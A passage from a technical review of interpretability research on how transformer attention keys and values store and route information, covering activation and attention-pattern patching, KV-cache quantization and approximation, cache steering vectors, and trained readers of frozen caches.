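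Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer. Across their 18 prompts, the median log-probability gap between 17 and 15 was 19.8, about fifty times the gap on this prompt. On a new prompt, the same neuron and head still shifted the probabilities, but the model always answered 17. The shares of 54% and 14% therefore apply to one case in which the model was almost undecided.

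### The name before the city

After reading "Anna Oslo", a language model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo". The query at the second "Anna" has to find the position of "Oslo", although the word "Oslo" has nothing to do with the name. This works because an earlier layer copies the name to that position. The key there then contains "Anna", and the value contains "Oslo".

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, tested this account in hybrid models, which combine full attention layers with recurrent layers or short-window attention. Disrupting the step that carries the preceding word to the city's position reduced the model's preference for the correct word over a wrong one from the same prompt. They then restored the original key in the next full attention layer and left the rest of the disruption in place.

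| Model | Preference lost (logits) | Regained with the original key | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small controlled model, two layers | 4.42 | 4.42 | 100.0% |
| Small controlled model, four layers | 6.49 | 6.37 | 98.2% |
| Recurrent hybrid, 79 million parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | 98.9% |
| Recurrent hybrid, 318 million parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 98.3% |

Two hybrids with short attention windows recovered fully on a similar measure. Cheng and colleagues report that restoring the value, the query or a key at another position helped much less. The figure for the 318-million-parameter model is the sum of the gains from two attention layers, so it is only a rough summary.

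A recovery near 100% means that the damage lowered the model's preference almost entirely through this one key. The damage removed only the link between the name and the city. The word "Oslo" was still in its place, and the query about Anna was unchanged. The two runs therefore differed in their information about where to read, and the key carried that difference, as in the box prompts with exchanged letters.

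In "Anna chose Oslo and Ben chose Rome", "chose" comes before both cities, so the key at "Oslo" has to contain earlier context as well as the preceding word to distinguish them. Cheng and colleagues report that the source key also carries the context that resolves such conflicts.

A model can also answer such questions without this kind of key. In one small controlled model with a strong recurrent memory, recall was high even though little information about the preceding word reached the city's position. The recurrent layer supplied the answer directly at the query. High accuracy on a lookup task therefore doesn't show that the model relies on these keys, even when the task seems suited to them.

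### Patching the attention weights

Some experiments leave both keys and values alone and replace the attention weights themselves. The patched head then computes

$$o = \sum_i a_i^{\text{source}}\,v_i^{\text{target}}.$$

Replacing a target run's attention weights with those from a source run, while keeping the target run's values, is often called a pattern patch. Because the weights are computed from queries and keys together, the result doesn't show which of the two caused the difference.

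A key patch can reverse the answer even when a pattern patch has no effect. In the sign-coded key described earlier, the first token's key is $(2zr, 0)$ and the query is $(r, 0)$, so the score is $2z$. A source prompt with the same $z$ and the opposite sign $r$ has the same attention weights as the target, so a pattern patch changes nothing. But copying only the source's key into the target changes the score to $-2z$, because the target's query still has the original sign, and this reverses the answer.

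Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used pattern patches on a variant of the box task. Their prompts put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swap the contents of the two boxes, and ask what Box R contains. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly in 89% of cases. The full model answered correctly in every case, and random sets of 38 heads reached 34%.

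For one group of these heads, Oh and Demberg patched the attention weights at the colon. The source prompt named the boxes in the opposite order, so its answer was the first item rather than the second. If the group controls where the model attends, the patch should raise the logit for the target prompt's own first item, "rabbit". That logit rose by 6.79. In a control, the source prompt had different items but the same box order as the target, so the correct position to attend to was the same. The logit for the source's item then rose by only 0.26.

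These heads resemble the relay heads in the vision-language model. The information they read at the colon indicates which item to look for, and other heads then use it in their queries to find the item. Further interventions suggest that the split between queries and keys depends on the model. Oh and Demberg report that the information linking boxes to items is in both queries and keys in the Gemma models, but mainly in the keys in the Llama models.

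### Moving the routing without the content

Pattern patches are more informative when compared with patches of the head's whole output. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) made this comparison in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. They trained small two-layer models to follow arrows on a graph. Suppose the source run is at node C, and its graph has an arrow from C to D. The target run is at node A, and its graph has arrows from A to B and from C to E.

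If the attention weights patched in from the source run determine only where the head reads, the target run should look up node C in its own graph and answer E, which it did in 77.8% of cases. Patching in the head's whole output instead should also bring over the source's content and give the answer D, which happened in 80.9% of cases. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, on questions about who holds a letter after a series of transfers. Patching the attention weights gave the expected answer in 71.1% of 256 cases, and patching the output did so in 93.8%.

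In a different kind of intervention, a small trained layer altered the hidden states before each of the later loops so that Ouro could follow longer chains of transfers. Of 256 questions with eight transfers, Ouro answered none correctly without this layer and 251 with it. Patching the attention weights from the altered run into the normal run gave 248 correct answers. Patching only the values gave none, as did patching weights from an unrelated problem or from the wrong loop.

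Both runs processed the same text, so the normal run already contained the facts to read, but its attention did not focus on the right tokens. The trained layer changes the hidden state at every token, which changes the queries, keys and values. The experiment shows that nearly all of the benefit came from the attention weights, but not how much came from the queries and how much from the keys.

In the small graph models, the attention weights accounted for only part of the effect. Patching the altered run's weights into the normal run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, while the altered run itself reached 99.7%. Patching the normal run's weights into the altered run lowered accuracy to 68.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that other parts of the hidden state also affect whether the patch succeeds.

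### A different meaning of "key"

Research on retrieval also uses "key" for the item a model needs in order to look something up, and Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) use it this way in *The Key Handoff*. For example, if a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model must first work out the key, "Alice", to say where the ball is. Kale and colleagues didn't patch the attention keys separately.

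One experiment copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another. This changes the query at that token but leaves the keys and values of the earlier text unchanged. In the source story, Alice is in the office. In the target story, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen, and Bob's sentence has the same position in the list as Alice's sentence in the source. The model should favour "office" if the copied vector contains a finished answer, "kitchen" if it contains a position in the list, and "garden" if it contains the name Alice.

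Just before the attention layer that does most of the lookup, the copied vector mainly had the effect expected if it carried the name. In one test, Kale and colleagues moved Alice to a different place in the target story without changing the copied vector, and the favoured answer changed to her new place. In three hybrid models, the place linked to Alice ranked first among seven candidates in 86%, 71% and 67% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. The vector also carried some information about the position in the list.

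In the source-key experiment, Cheng and colleagues repaired the stored key and left the query unchanged, whereas Kale and colleagues changed the vector that forms the query and left the stored keys unchanged. Either change can redirect the attention weights, so patching the attention pattern alone can't show whether the key or the query was responsible.

The study also found that, across 12 models, the influence of the lookup item fell when the vector passed through the attention layer that used it. In three hybrids, that layer was the last one with attention, and the influence disappeared completely. But in all 12 models, a linear probe could still read the name from the vector afterwards, although little or nothing in the rest of the network could use it for a lookup.

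Some hybrid models can also look up facts through recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. Writing a different fact into the memory of those layers raised the odds of the corresponding answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in the models where it worked. Patching only keys and values would miss this route.

### Setting one half to zero

Patching needs a source run, but software that updates a cache may not have one. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, tested whether zeroing the keys, the values or both would stop a model from using an outdated record, such as a 12-hour meeting length that the conversation later corrects to 18. None of the three operations both strengthened the preference for the new fact and kept the other answers accurate enough in all nine models tested.

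Comparing source and target prompts doesn't let us predict the effect of zeroing a key or value, because a vector of zeros doesn't come from another prompt. Zeroing a key lowers the token's attention weight if the key's original score was positive, and raises it if the score was negative. The same edit could therefore weaken an old record in one model and strengthen it in another. Zeroing the value avoids this problem, because it leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged.

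Even hiding the whole record has side effects. In one task, the correction contained only the new number and an instruction to use the earlier unit. Masking the old record increased the preference for the new number in all eight models tested, but six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit or got it wrong, and others failed to stop after answering. When Zhou and colleagues masked only the old number and left the unit visible, all eight models gave complete answers to all 60 questions.

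Old information can also survive in the entries of later tokens, which attended to the record before the edit. In a task with chains of facts, Zhou and colleagues masked the outdated records and then recomputed the later entries without them. Accuracy on questions about the earlier state fell by a further 20 to 41 percentage points. The original later keys and values had therefore preserved relations from records that the model could no longer read directly.

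## Why do keys and values tolerate noise, approximation and added vectors differently?

Engineers approximate keys and values to compress the cache, and researchers add vectors to them to steer a model. As with zeroing, we can't predict the effects of these edits by comparing two prompts. Published results also seem to conflict on whether keys or values are more fragile. In one experiment, approximating the values reduced accuracy more than approximating the keys. In another, noise in a few key coordinates ruined the answers, while the same amount of noise in the values had no measurable effect. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in the errors and in how precisely the model must locate a particular token for each task.

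### Predicting half of the heads from the others

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one head's keys are often close to a linear combination of the keys of a few other heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from five other heads explained 76% of the variance in the keys on average. Software can therefore store the keys of only some heads and compute the rest from them. The study did this for half of the heads and measured the model's average accuracy on maths tasks.

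| Predicted from other heads | Average accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.77% | – |
| Half of the keys | 34.80% | 1.97 |
| Half of the values | 32.47% | 4.30 |
| Half of both | 30.04% | 6.73 |

(The paper labels these figures GSM8K, which is one maths benchmark, but the first and last match its average over six maths tasks.)

According to the study, values are harder to predict than keys, so the table doesn't establish that the model needs its values to be more accurate. As OLMo-2-7B trained, the key matrices of the heads in a layer came to share more and more directions, while the value matrices stayed nearly orthogonal. A prediction from other heads would then miss more of a value than of a key. So the two edits probably differed in size, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the model tolerates an error of a given size in keys or in values. This explanation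 relies on measurements from OLMo-2-7B, but the accuracy figures come from a different model.

The loss of accuracy varied a lot between tasks. With half of both keys and values predicted, accuracy fell from 75.35% to 71.03% on GSM8K and from 42.40% to 26.11% on algebra problems.

### Distant keys that keep the loss low and find nothing

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) replaced the keys of distant tokens in Mistral-7B with keys that depend only on which token it is. This hardly changed the model's loss, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct next token, measured in nats. But the model could no longer retrieve a single "needle", a seven-digit code planted in a long document and then asked for by name. When Oskin made the distant values depend only on the token instead, the loss rose by 0.44 nats from 1.919.

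The lookup fails because a query about a named code has to match the digits that follow that name, and a key that contains only the digit doesn't identify the name before it. The key at "Oslo" needs to contain "Anna" in the earlier example for the same reason. The model also has to tell the digits apart to copy them in order. In a related test, Oskin gave all the digits of a code the same key. Between 70% and 99% of the attention to distant text still went to the right passage, but the model retrieved none of the 16 codes correctly.

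The average loss barely registers such a failure because few tokens depend on a lookup of this kind. Suppose a document has 32,768 tokens, and at one place the model must copy a seven-digit code from much earlier. If damage to the keys reduces it from certainty to guessing among ten digits, it loses $\ln 10 = 2.3$ nats on each digit, or 16.1 in total. Averaged over the document, that is 0.0005 nats per token. Most other predictions need less precise addressing, or none at a distance. When Mistral-7B read novels in windows of 2,048 tokens, about half of the attention went to the current token and the 64 before it. (This leaves out attention to *sinks*, such as the first token, which heads attend to when they have nothing useful to read.)

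Oskin also shortened the distant keys by dropping some of the coordinate pairs that rotary encoding rotates, starting with the fastest. With the 22 slowest of 64 pairs, the model picked the right code out of three similar ones in 16 of 16 documents. With the 15 slowest, it did so in 14. The loss stayed between 2.1944 and 2.1948 throughout. Two failures in 16 are weak evidence of where retrieval starts to get worse, but they show that the loss can't be relied on to detect it.

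Keys and values don't rank consistently by loss either. For Llama-3.1-8B, Oskin reports that keys computed by a fitted map raised the loss by 0.386 nats, while artificial values raised it by only 0.017. The order was the opposite in Mistral-7B, but the replacements differed between the two tests, so we can't attribute the reversal to the models alone. Neither replacement allowed the model to retrieve a needle.

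### The nearest real key

Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Close Enough is Nowhere Near*, tested whether a real key from another text could replace the original. Given passages that contained the answer to a question, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 66.5% of 200 cases. With the answer blanked out, it scored 18.0%. The researchers then collected 6,000 keys per layer that the model had produced on other passages, and replaced each original key with the nearest of these. They left the values unchanged, including those at the answer.

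According to a companion paper, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026), the nearest keys had a cosine similarity of 0.826 with the originals, and the resulting attention scores correlated at 0.892 with the original scores. Yet with replacements in all 28 layers, the model answered no question correctly. For comparison, Deng and colleagues added random noise scaled to give about the same cosine similarity.

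| Layers changed, counting from the first | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest real keys | 66.5% | 69.5% | 74.5% | 61.5% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Noise | 66.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The zero is well below the 18.0% that the model scores when the passage lacks the answer, so the wrong keys also stopped it from using the rest of the passage. But the model tolerated real keys from other texts in several early layers, while noise in just one layer ruined its answers. Cosine similarity to the original keys does not explain this difference.

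A correlation of 0.892 between scores leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. If the scores in a head have a standard deviation of 3, the typical error is about 1.4, which multiplies or divides a token's exponential by about four before the softmax normalises it. This happens in every head and every layer. Deng and colleagues also blame the competition between tokens in the softmax, where a small error can change which token gets the most attention, though their evidence is mostly indirect.

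They also compared keys and values by replacing the same share of coordinates in each with noise. This test used the passages without the answer, so the score without noise was 18.0%. Replacing 5% of the value coordinates lowered the score only to 17.5%, but replacing 5% of the key coordinates lowered it to 1.8%. Replacing 25% of the value coordinates lowered it to 2.8%.

Deng and colleagues point out that cosine similarity ranks some of these edits backwards. Damaged values with a similarity of 0.9982 gave worse results than damaged keys with 0.9949. However, replacing a quarter of a vector's coordinates with equally strong noise should lower that vector's similarity to about 0.75. The 0.9982 was probably measured over the keys and values together, with the much longer key vectors dominating the result. If so, this reversal mainly shows that a combined measure can miss damage to the values.

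### Errors of the same size

In the earlier example, the query has a score of 2 with the key for "needle" and 0 with the key for "comb". A compression method could add an error of the same length to both keys, just long enough to change a score by 1.5 if the error points along the query.

| Key errors | Scores | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| At right angles to the query | 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 |
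| Along the query, the same for both keys | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| Along the query, in opposite directions | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.269, 0.731 |

All three errors produce the same distance between the original and compressed keys, but only the last one changes what the head reads.

Ruiz Williams (2026), in *HeadQ*, therefore measures a key error by what it does to the scores. If $\delta s_j$ is the change in token $j$'s score and $a_j$ its attention weight, the measure is

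$$I = \sum_j a_j\Big(\delta s_j - \sum_i a_i\,\delta s_i\Big)^2.$$

This is the attention-weighted variance of the score errors. Subtracting the average removes any change that all the scores share. For small errors, $I/2$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new attention weights, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The errors in the last row of the table are too large for the approximation to be accurate: it gives 0.47, while the exact divergence is 0.83.

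In six models, Ruiz Williams tested how well this measure and the mean squared error of the keys each predicted the divergence caused by quantization, which stores each number with only a few bits. The rank correlation for the score-based measure was at least 0.991 in five models and 0.696 in Pythia-160M. For mean squared error, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.38. In Pythia-160M, the score-based measure predicted divergence poorly where one token had most of the attention and quantization moved that attention to another token, as in the last row of the table.

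Errors in the scores predict changes in the attention weights, as expected, because the scores determine the weights. Ruiz Williams ran a stricter test by measuring changes in the model's next-token predictions. He changed cached keys by errors of equal mean squared size that either did or didn't affect the scores. In GPT-2, the errors that affected the scores changed the predictions more at all 48 places he tested, for each of three kinds of quantization. The results were mostly similar in Pythia-160M, but for one kind of quantization, even errors that should have left the attention weights unchanged had a sizeable effect on the predictions.

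He also used the idea to repair compressed keys. Storing each key of Qwen2-0.5B with two bits per number raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) by 41.5%. Adding a small correction, restricted to the four directions that queries used most, cut this increase to 6.0%. The method didn't help Mistral 7B, where two-bit keys had raised perplexity by only 2.1%. These tests used four short stretches of text, so they don't show how well the method preserves long-range retrieval.

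A value error is scaled by its token's attention weight, so if errors at different tokens are uncorrelated, the squared error in the output is roughly

$$\sum_j a_j^2\,\lVert \delta v_j\rVert^2.$$

With the weights above, an error at "needle" adds about 55 times as much to this sum as an equally large error at "comb". Averaging over many tokens also reduces random errors. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens with independent errors of equal length, the error in its output is typically a tenth of that length.

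Random errors in keys also partly average out while they are small, but they become much more damaging when the head has to find one token among many. If the right token has a score of 9 and 1,000 others have a score of 0, the right token gets a weight of 0.89. Adding independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the other scores raises some of their exponentials far more than it lowers others. The sum of their exponentials grows by a factor of about $e^2$, and the right token's weight drops to about 0.52. Noise in the values of those 1,000 tokens would have had little effect, because each had a weight of only about 0.0001.

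Removing the same number of coordinates from the same keys can have very different effects, depending on which coordinates are removed. When Oskin kept only the 15 slowest-turning pairs in keys older than 1,024 tokens, Mistral-7B's loss rose by 0.032 nats and the model still found all 38 planted codes. When only the 15 fastest pairs were kept, the loss rose by 6.85 nats and the model found none of 30. In that case, the sinks' share of attention fell from 45.9% to 0.05%, so heads attended to tokens that normally receive little attention.

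### Adding a vector to the cache

Steering adds a chosen vector, so its errors don't average out like random noise. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, wrote pairs of code examples, one with careful error handling and one without, and ran the model on both. He then added the difference between their cached values to the values of a fresh cache:

$$v' = v + \alpha\,(v_{\text{good}} - v_{\text{bad}}).$$

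The keys stayed the same. On 15 programming tasks, he scored the model's code from 0 to 9 for defensive patterns such as error handling. In Qwen3-8B the score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 at $\alpha = 2$, and in Llama-3.1-8B from 1.47 to 2.47 at $\alpha = 1.5$. All the code was still syntactically valid. Putting the examples in the prompt raised the scores further, to 3.67 and 3.80.

Pustovit first tried this arithmetic on both keys and values, but at $\alpha = 1$ only 27% of the outputs were coherent. He attributes the failure to rotary encoding, because adding keys with different rotations produces vectors that make no sense at any position.

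However, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, had already steered models by editing both keys and values. To make small models reason step by step, they compared prompts whose worked examples included the reasoning with prompts whose examples didn't. They measured how the keys and values at the last token differed between the two kinds of prompt, averaged these differences, and added the averages at one token of a new prompt, in every layer. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On the maths problems of GSM8K it fell slightly, from 68.5% to 67.2%.

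A model can therefore still produce coherent output after vectors are added to its keys. But Belitsky and colleagues tuned separate strengths for the key and value vectors and applied both together, so we can't tell from the results how much the key vector contributed. They also edited only one token, so every other key would still work even if that token's key became useless.

### Was it the rotation or the softmax?

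Rotation is only a problem for this arithmetic when the positions differ. If the good and bad examples have keys $k_g$ and $k_b$ at the same position $p$, the rotation factors out:

$$R_pk_g - R_pk_b = R_p(k_g-k_b).$$

Adding the result to another key at position $p$ is the same as adding $k_g-k_b$ before the rotation. If the positions differ, two keys that were identical before rotation no longer cancel when subtracted. In Mistral-7B, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions makes a full turn every six tokens and the slowest every five million, so a shift of a few tokens changes the fast pairs a lot and the slow ones very little. Pustovit's paired examples had the same structure and variable names, but careful code contains checks that careless code lacks, so some tokens were probably misaligned. His explanation could therefore account for part of the damage.

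The softmax could cause the same failure even with perfectly aligned keys. The added key vectors change different tokens' scores by different amounts, and the ratio of the tokens' weights changes exponentially with $\alpha$. If an edit raises one score by 3 relative to another at $\alpha = 1$, it multiplies the ratio of their weights by about 20. At $\alpha = 2$, the same edit multiplies the ratio by about 400. Doubling $\alpha$ for a value edit only doubles the change in that layer's output.

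Several results suggest that keys are fragile even without rotation. Deng and colleagues repeated the replacement of all keys by their nearest real neighbours in seven models, including GPT-2, which doesn't rotate its keys. At most 0.8% of answers were correct in any model. In the quantization tests on GPT-2, predictions also changed when key errors affected the scores. Belitsky and colleagues subtracted the keys of prompts with and without written-out reasoning. These prompts differ in length, so their last tokens usually have different positions. Their formulas don't undo the rotation before the subtraction, yet the steered models still gave sensible answers. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 results because they edited only one token and tuned the key strength.

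Edits to values can destroy coherence too. In Qwen3-8B, the share of valid outputs dropped to 20% at $\alpha = 3$, and in Llama-3.1-8B to 27% at $\alpha = 7$. This probably happens because a large enough vector pushes the output far outside the range that later layers normally receive; rotation can't be the cause here.

I suspect the softmax matters more than rotation, but Pustovit's experiment doesn't separate the two. An experimenter could separate them by undoing the rotation, adding the key vectors and rotating the result again. If the outputs became coherent, rotation was the main problem. If they didn't, she could add one shared vector of the same length to all the rotated keys. This should have no effect if the damage comes from changes in the relative scores.

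### Sensitivity doesn't give a location

Noise, approximation and added vectors each change more than one fact at a time. Noise in a key can disrupt a lookup whether the key contains the answer, the name that leads to it, or only enough information to keep the token from attracting unwanted attention. Tolerance is also ambiguous. The model may still work with an approximate key because the approximation kept the important directions, because another head does the same job, or because the task never needed that key.

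Successful steering has a similar problem. Pustovit found that editing only the middle third of the layers in Qwen3-8B gave the same score as editing all of them, while editing the last third had almost no effect. This shows only where an added vector can make the code more defensive, though Pustovit takes it as a hint about where "style" is represented in the model. The model might normally store its preference for defensive code elsewhere, or in a different form, and still respond to a vector added in the middle layers.

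A model's accuracy can depend on its keys even when the keys can't supply the answer, as the companion paper by Deng and colleagues illustrates. Wrong keys had reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy to zero. Deng and colleagues ran the same model on a passage with the answer blanked out, and copied in vectors from a run on the full passage. Copying the keys never raised accuracy clearly above the level without the answer, at any depth they tried. Copying the values helped somewhat, but only when done in every layer from a chosen one onwards. Copying the residual stream worked best.

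## Does a cache hold information that the model does not retrieve?

The keys and values stored for a sentence can contain a fact that the model doesn't retrieve when answering a question that requires it. A probe can detect such a fact but can't show whether the model could use it to answer. Wu and Shomali therefore kept the stored keys and values fixed and trained the model to read them.

### A frozen writer and a trained reader

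Each prompt for the box task describes the boxes ("Box F has the needle."), then gives an operation ("Swap the contents of Box F and Box B."), and ends with a question ("Box F contains:"). The operation line doesn't name any item, but the model processes it after the descriptions, so its keys and values can contain information about the items described earlier, such as the needle and the comb.

The unmodified model, which Wu and Shomali call the *writer*, processes everything before the question and fills the cache. The *reader* is the same model processing the question and answer tokens, where it can also use an adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to the existing ones. The adapter is off while the writer fills the cache, so training can't change what the stored entries contain, only how later tokens use them. Wu and Shomali then masked the descriptions, so the reader could attend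 to the operation line but not to any line that names an item.

One group of readers trained with the descriptions masked, and a second group trained on the same examples in the same order with everything visible. The table shows how often the readers named the right item when tested with the descriptions masked. The ranges cover two questions and three training runs, with 32 test cases each.

| Model | Untrained reader | Trained with everything visible | Trained with descriptions masked |
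|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 0–9% | 75–97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 3–25% | 88–97% |
| Mistral-7B | 0–6% | 0–25% | 78–100% |

Practice on the task doesn't explain this difference, because both groups of trained readers had the same amount.

The untrained readers did respond to the operation line, and could name one of the boxes it mentioned in every test case. In Llama-3.2-1B, Wu and Shomali replaced that line's keys and values with those from a prompt with different items. The logits shifted towards the other prompt's answer in all 32 cases, but the model's answer changed in only one.

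### What does the operation line contain?

A second task used short programs, which make it easier to separate the facts an operation involves from those it doesn't. Each program assigns numbers to four variables, then includes a line such as `a = b + 1`. Wu and Shomali trained readers of Llama-3.1-8B to report all four variables from this line alone.

The readers learned to report `a` and `b` but not the two variables that the line doesn't mention. In one training run, the average loss fell from 2.43 to 1.34 nats for `a` and from 2.37 to 0.99 for `b`. For the other two it ended at 2.80 and 2.81, close to the 2.77 expected from guessing among the 16 possible numbers. The same adapter had the same training for all four variables, so training alone isn't enough for a reader to recover an arbitrary number.

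Access to more text doesn't help either. In a test with swapped variables, Wu and Shomali added a comment after the operation, "state saved after the swap". Its keys and values came from a position that could attend to everything the operation line could, and more. But readers given only the comment were right about 6% of the time, while the best readers of the operation line reached more than 70% on the same data.

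The evidence that the line stores exactly the variables it mentions is a little weaker than it looks from these numbers, because Wu and Shomali chose to compare mentioned with unmentioned variables after their planned comparison for `a = b + 1` showed no effect. The planned comparison showed no effect because it also required the answer about an unmentioned variable to change.

### Using the address but not the number

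Suppose a target program sets `a = 14`, `b = 18`, `c = 20` and `d = 11`, then runs `a = b + 1`, which makes `a` 19. A source program has the same four numbers but runs `a = c + 1`, which makes `a` 21. Wu and Shomali copied the keys and values of the source's operation line into the target run and asked the model for the value of `a`.

The untrained Llama-3.1-8B then answered 21 in 64.2% of 120 cases, compared with 0.8% without the copy. The copied entries could have supplied the already computed answer, 21, or led the model to look up `c` in the target prompt. When Wu and Shomali masked the line `c = 20` in that prompt, the model never answered 21, so it had been using the copied entries to choose which line to read.

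In the test of stored content, the source program sets `b` to 22 and runs `a = b + 1`, which gives 23. This time the reader had no access to any of the four assignments in the target, so it could produce 23 only from the copied entries. The untrained model did so in 11.7% of cases, and three trained readers in 46.7%, 50.0% and 50.8%. Without the copy, or with a copy from an unrelated program, they gave that number in at most 5.0% of cases.

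The untrained model doesn't use the stored number even when it has no better source. When Wu and Shomali masked only the line that assigns `b`, the model's accuracy dropped from 93.3% to zero. The trained readers could still retrieve some of the stored numbers with that line masked.

The routing remained after training. In the trained readers, the share of answers that followed `c` rose by 62.5 to 94.2 percentage points after the copy from `a = c + 1`. The result also held in Mistral-7B, although the difference in stored content was smaller. The untrained model already gave the source's number in 19.2% of cases, and training raised this to 30.0–32.5%.

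Wu and Shomali say that the stored entry addresses a line by its value instead of its name, but this describes the trained readers better than the untrained model. In one test, the copied entry named `b` and contained the number 22, while in the target only `c` was 22. Trained readers followed the number to `c` in 30.0% to 50.8% of cases, and the untrained model did so in 2.5%. When Wu and Shomali varied one property at a time, the untrained model's answer changed with the name in 41% of cases, with the line's position in 32% and with the number in 13%.

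### One token in the middle layers

Both uses depend mainly on the same token, the `b` on the right-hand side of `a = b + 1`. In the untrained Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the entries for this token in layers 12 to 15 with those for a variable without a value lowered accuracy by 75 points. In about half of cases, the model then added 1 to the old value of `a`, as if the line had been `a = a + 1`.

The trained readers retrieved the number from the same token. Copying that token's keys and values in all layers gave the source's answer in 47.5% to 52.5% of cases, about as often as copying the whole line. Copying the whole line only in layers 12 to 15 raised the rate by 21 to 33 percentage points. Layers 8 to 11 contributed 4 to 12 points, and the remaining layers contributed nothing. In Mistral-7B, layers 14 to 17 had the largest effect.

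The token seems to hold the operation's input rather than its result. After the copy, questions about `b` produced the source's value of `b` in 46.7% to 55.8% of cases. The trained reader therefore probably retrieves 22 and adds 1 to answer a question about `a`.

### How much does the reader work out for itself?

The reader is much more powerful than a linear probe. Its adapter has 13.6 million trainable parameters in the 8B model, while a linear probe that maps a vector of 1,000 coordinates to one of 16 numbers has about 16,000. The information must be in the operation line's entries, because the reader has no other access to the numbers, but the reader may have to transform it considerably to produce the answer. Large probes have a similar problem, because they can learn part of the task themselves.

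The readers' errors suggest that they learned something specific about the possible answers during training. Wu and Shomali trained them on numbers from 10 to 25, and their accuracy fell to 3.0%, 4.0% and 16.8% on swap problems with numbers from 30 to 45. Accuracy stayed at 71.1% or higher when only the other numbers were out of range, but fell to 18.0% or lower when only the answer was. Training on numbers from 10 to 99 restored some of the accuracy on 30 to 45, but not on 200 to 299. We would expect this if the adapter had learned to turn a stored vector into each particular answer, a bit like a classifier with one output per number.

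Wu and Shomali didn't compare adapters of different sizes, so we don't know how much of this learning the readers need. With all the lines visible again, the trained adapter lowered accuracy on swap problems by 1.7 to 16.8 points.

### Neither half has a known role

Every transplant moved keys and values together, so these experiments can't show that the keys at `b` determine where the model attends and the values contain the number.

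Keys and values could each control routing or carry a number to the answer. The value at `b` could control routing by carrying a variable's name to later layers, as the relay heads' values did with a location in the vision-language model. A number could also reach the answer through a key, as in the constructed head whose keys controlled the output.

Training different parts of the adapter also doesn't show where the earlier entry stores the number. An adapter on only the query and key matrices worked about as well as the full one, and an adapter on only the value and output matrices also recovered stored information, though less reliably. But both adapters act at the question and answer tokens, so the results show only how reading from the entry can be changed.

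### When the model does retrieve what it stored

Without further training, a model can't retrieve everything a cache contains, but it can retrieve a lot. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Wu and Shomali let Llama-3.1-8B process the whole problem and then masked the question, leaving only the answer choices visible. Accuracy fell only from 63.8% to 59.9%. When the model had processed a question from another subject before the same choices, accuracy was 29.9%. The keys and values of the choices therefore contained information about the question, and the model used it without further training.

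The results were very different for stories in which a character moves an object. With only the sentence about the move visible, the untrained model correctly named the object's original location in 4.0% of cases, while trained readers did so in 97.0% to 100%. On GSM8K maths problems whose answer wasn't visible elsewhere, training raised accuracy in the 1B model from 2.3% to between 20.5% and 23.3%.

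One reason for the difference may be that answer choices are usually hard to compare without relating them to the question, so it makes sense for the model to begin relating them at the choices. In the story, the model can normally attend to the sentence that says where the object was. Wu and Shomali didn't test this explanation.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports another case in which a model uses a stored result. The models had to apply a rule to a field in the prompt to make a decision, such as whether to cancel or deny a request. A probe could read both the decision and the identity of the field from the same punctuation token after the rule. Replacing the cache entries after the rule with those from a prompt with the opposite decision reversed the decision almost completely. Replacing only the entry for the word that differed between the two rules had no effect.

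When the model answered, it was therefore using a decision stored in later entries and no longer needed to read the rule word. The eight most effective later positions together recovered 74% to 79% of the effect, while eight random ones recovered at most 3.5%. The probe succeeded on both facts, so its results couldn't have predicted this. The transplants again moved keys and values together.

### Decodable steps of a calculation

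In these experiments the answer was in the cache in some usable form. A probe can also find intermediate results that look like steps of the model's calculation but don't pass through the entries where the probe finds them. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this with a task whose solution we can write down exactly. A small transformer sees a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and has to give that digit of $N$ in base $B$:

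$$y = \left\lfloor\frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

The model might calculate the answer by dividing, rounding down and taking the remainder modulo $B$. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the division gives 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder of 15 modulo 16 is 15. Three ten-layer models trained from scratch averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they hadn't seen in training.

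The prompt gives $N$, $B$ and $D$ in that order, so the token for $D$ can attend to all three. Linear probes on the residual stream at this token decoded $B^D$ perfectly and the quotient $N/B^D$ almost perfectly ($R^2=0.96$). A linear regression on the raw numbers $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached only 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model calculates the quotient at $D$ and passes it to the position that writes the answer.

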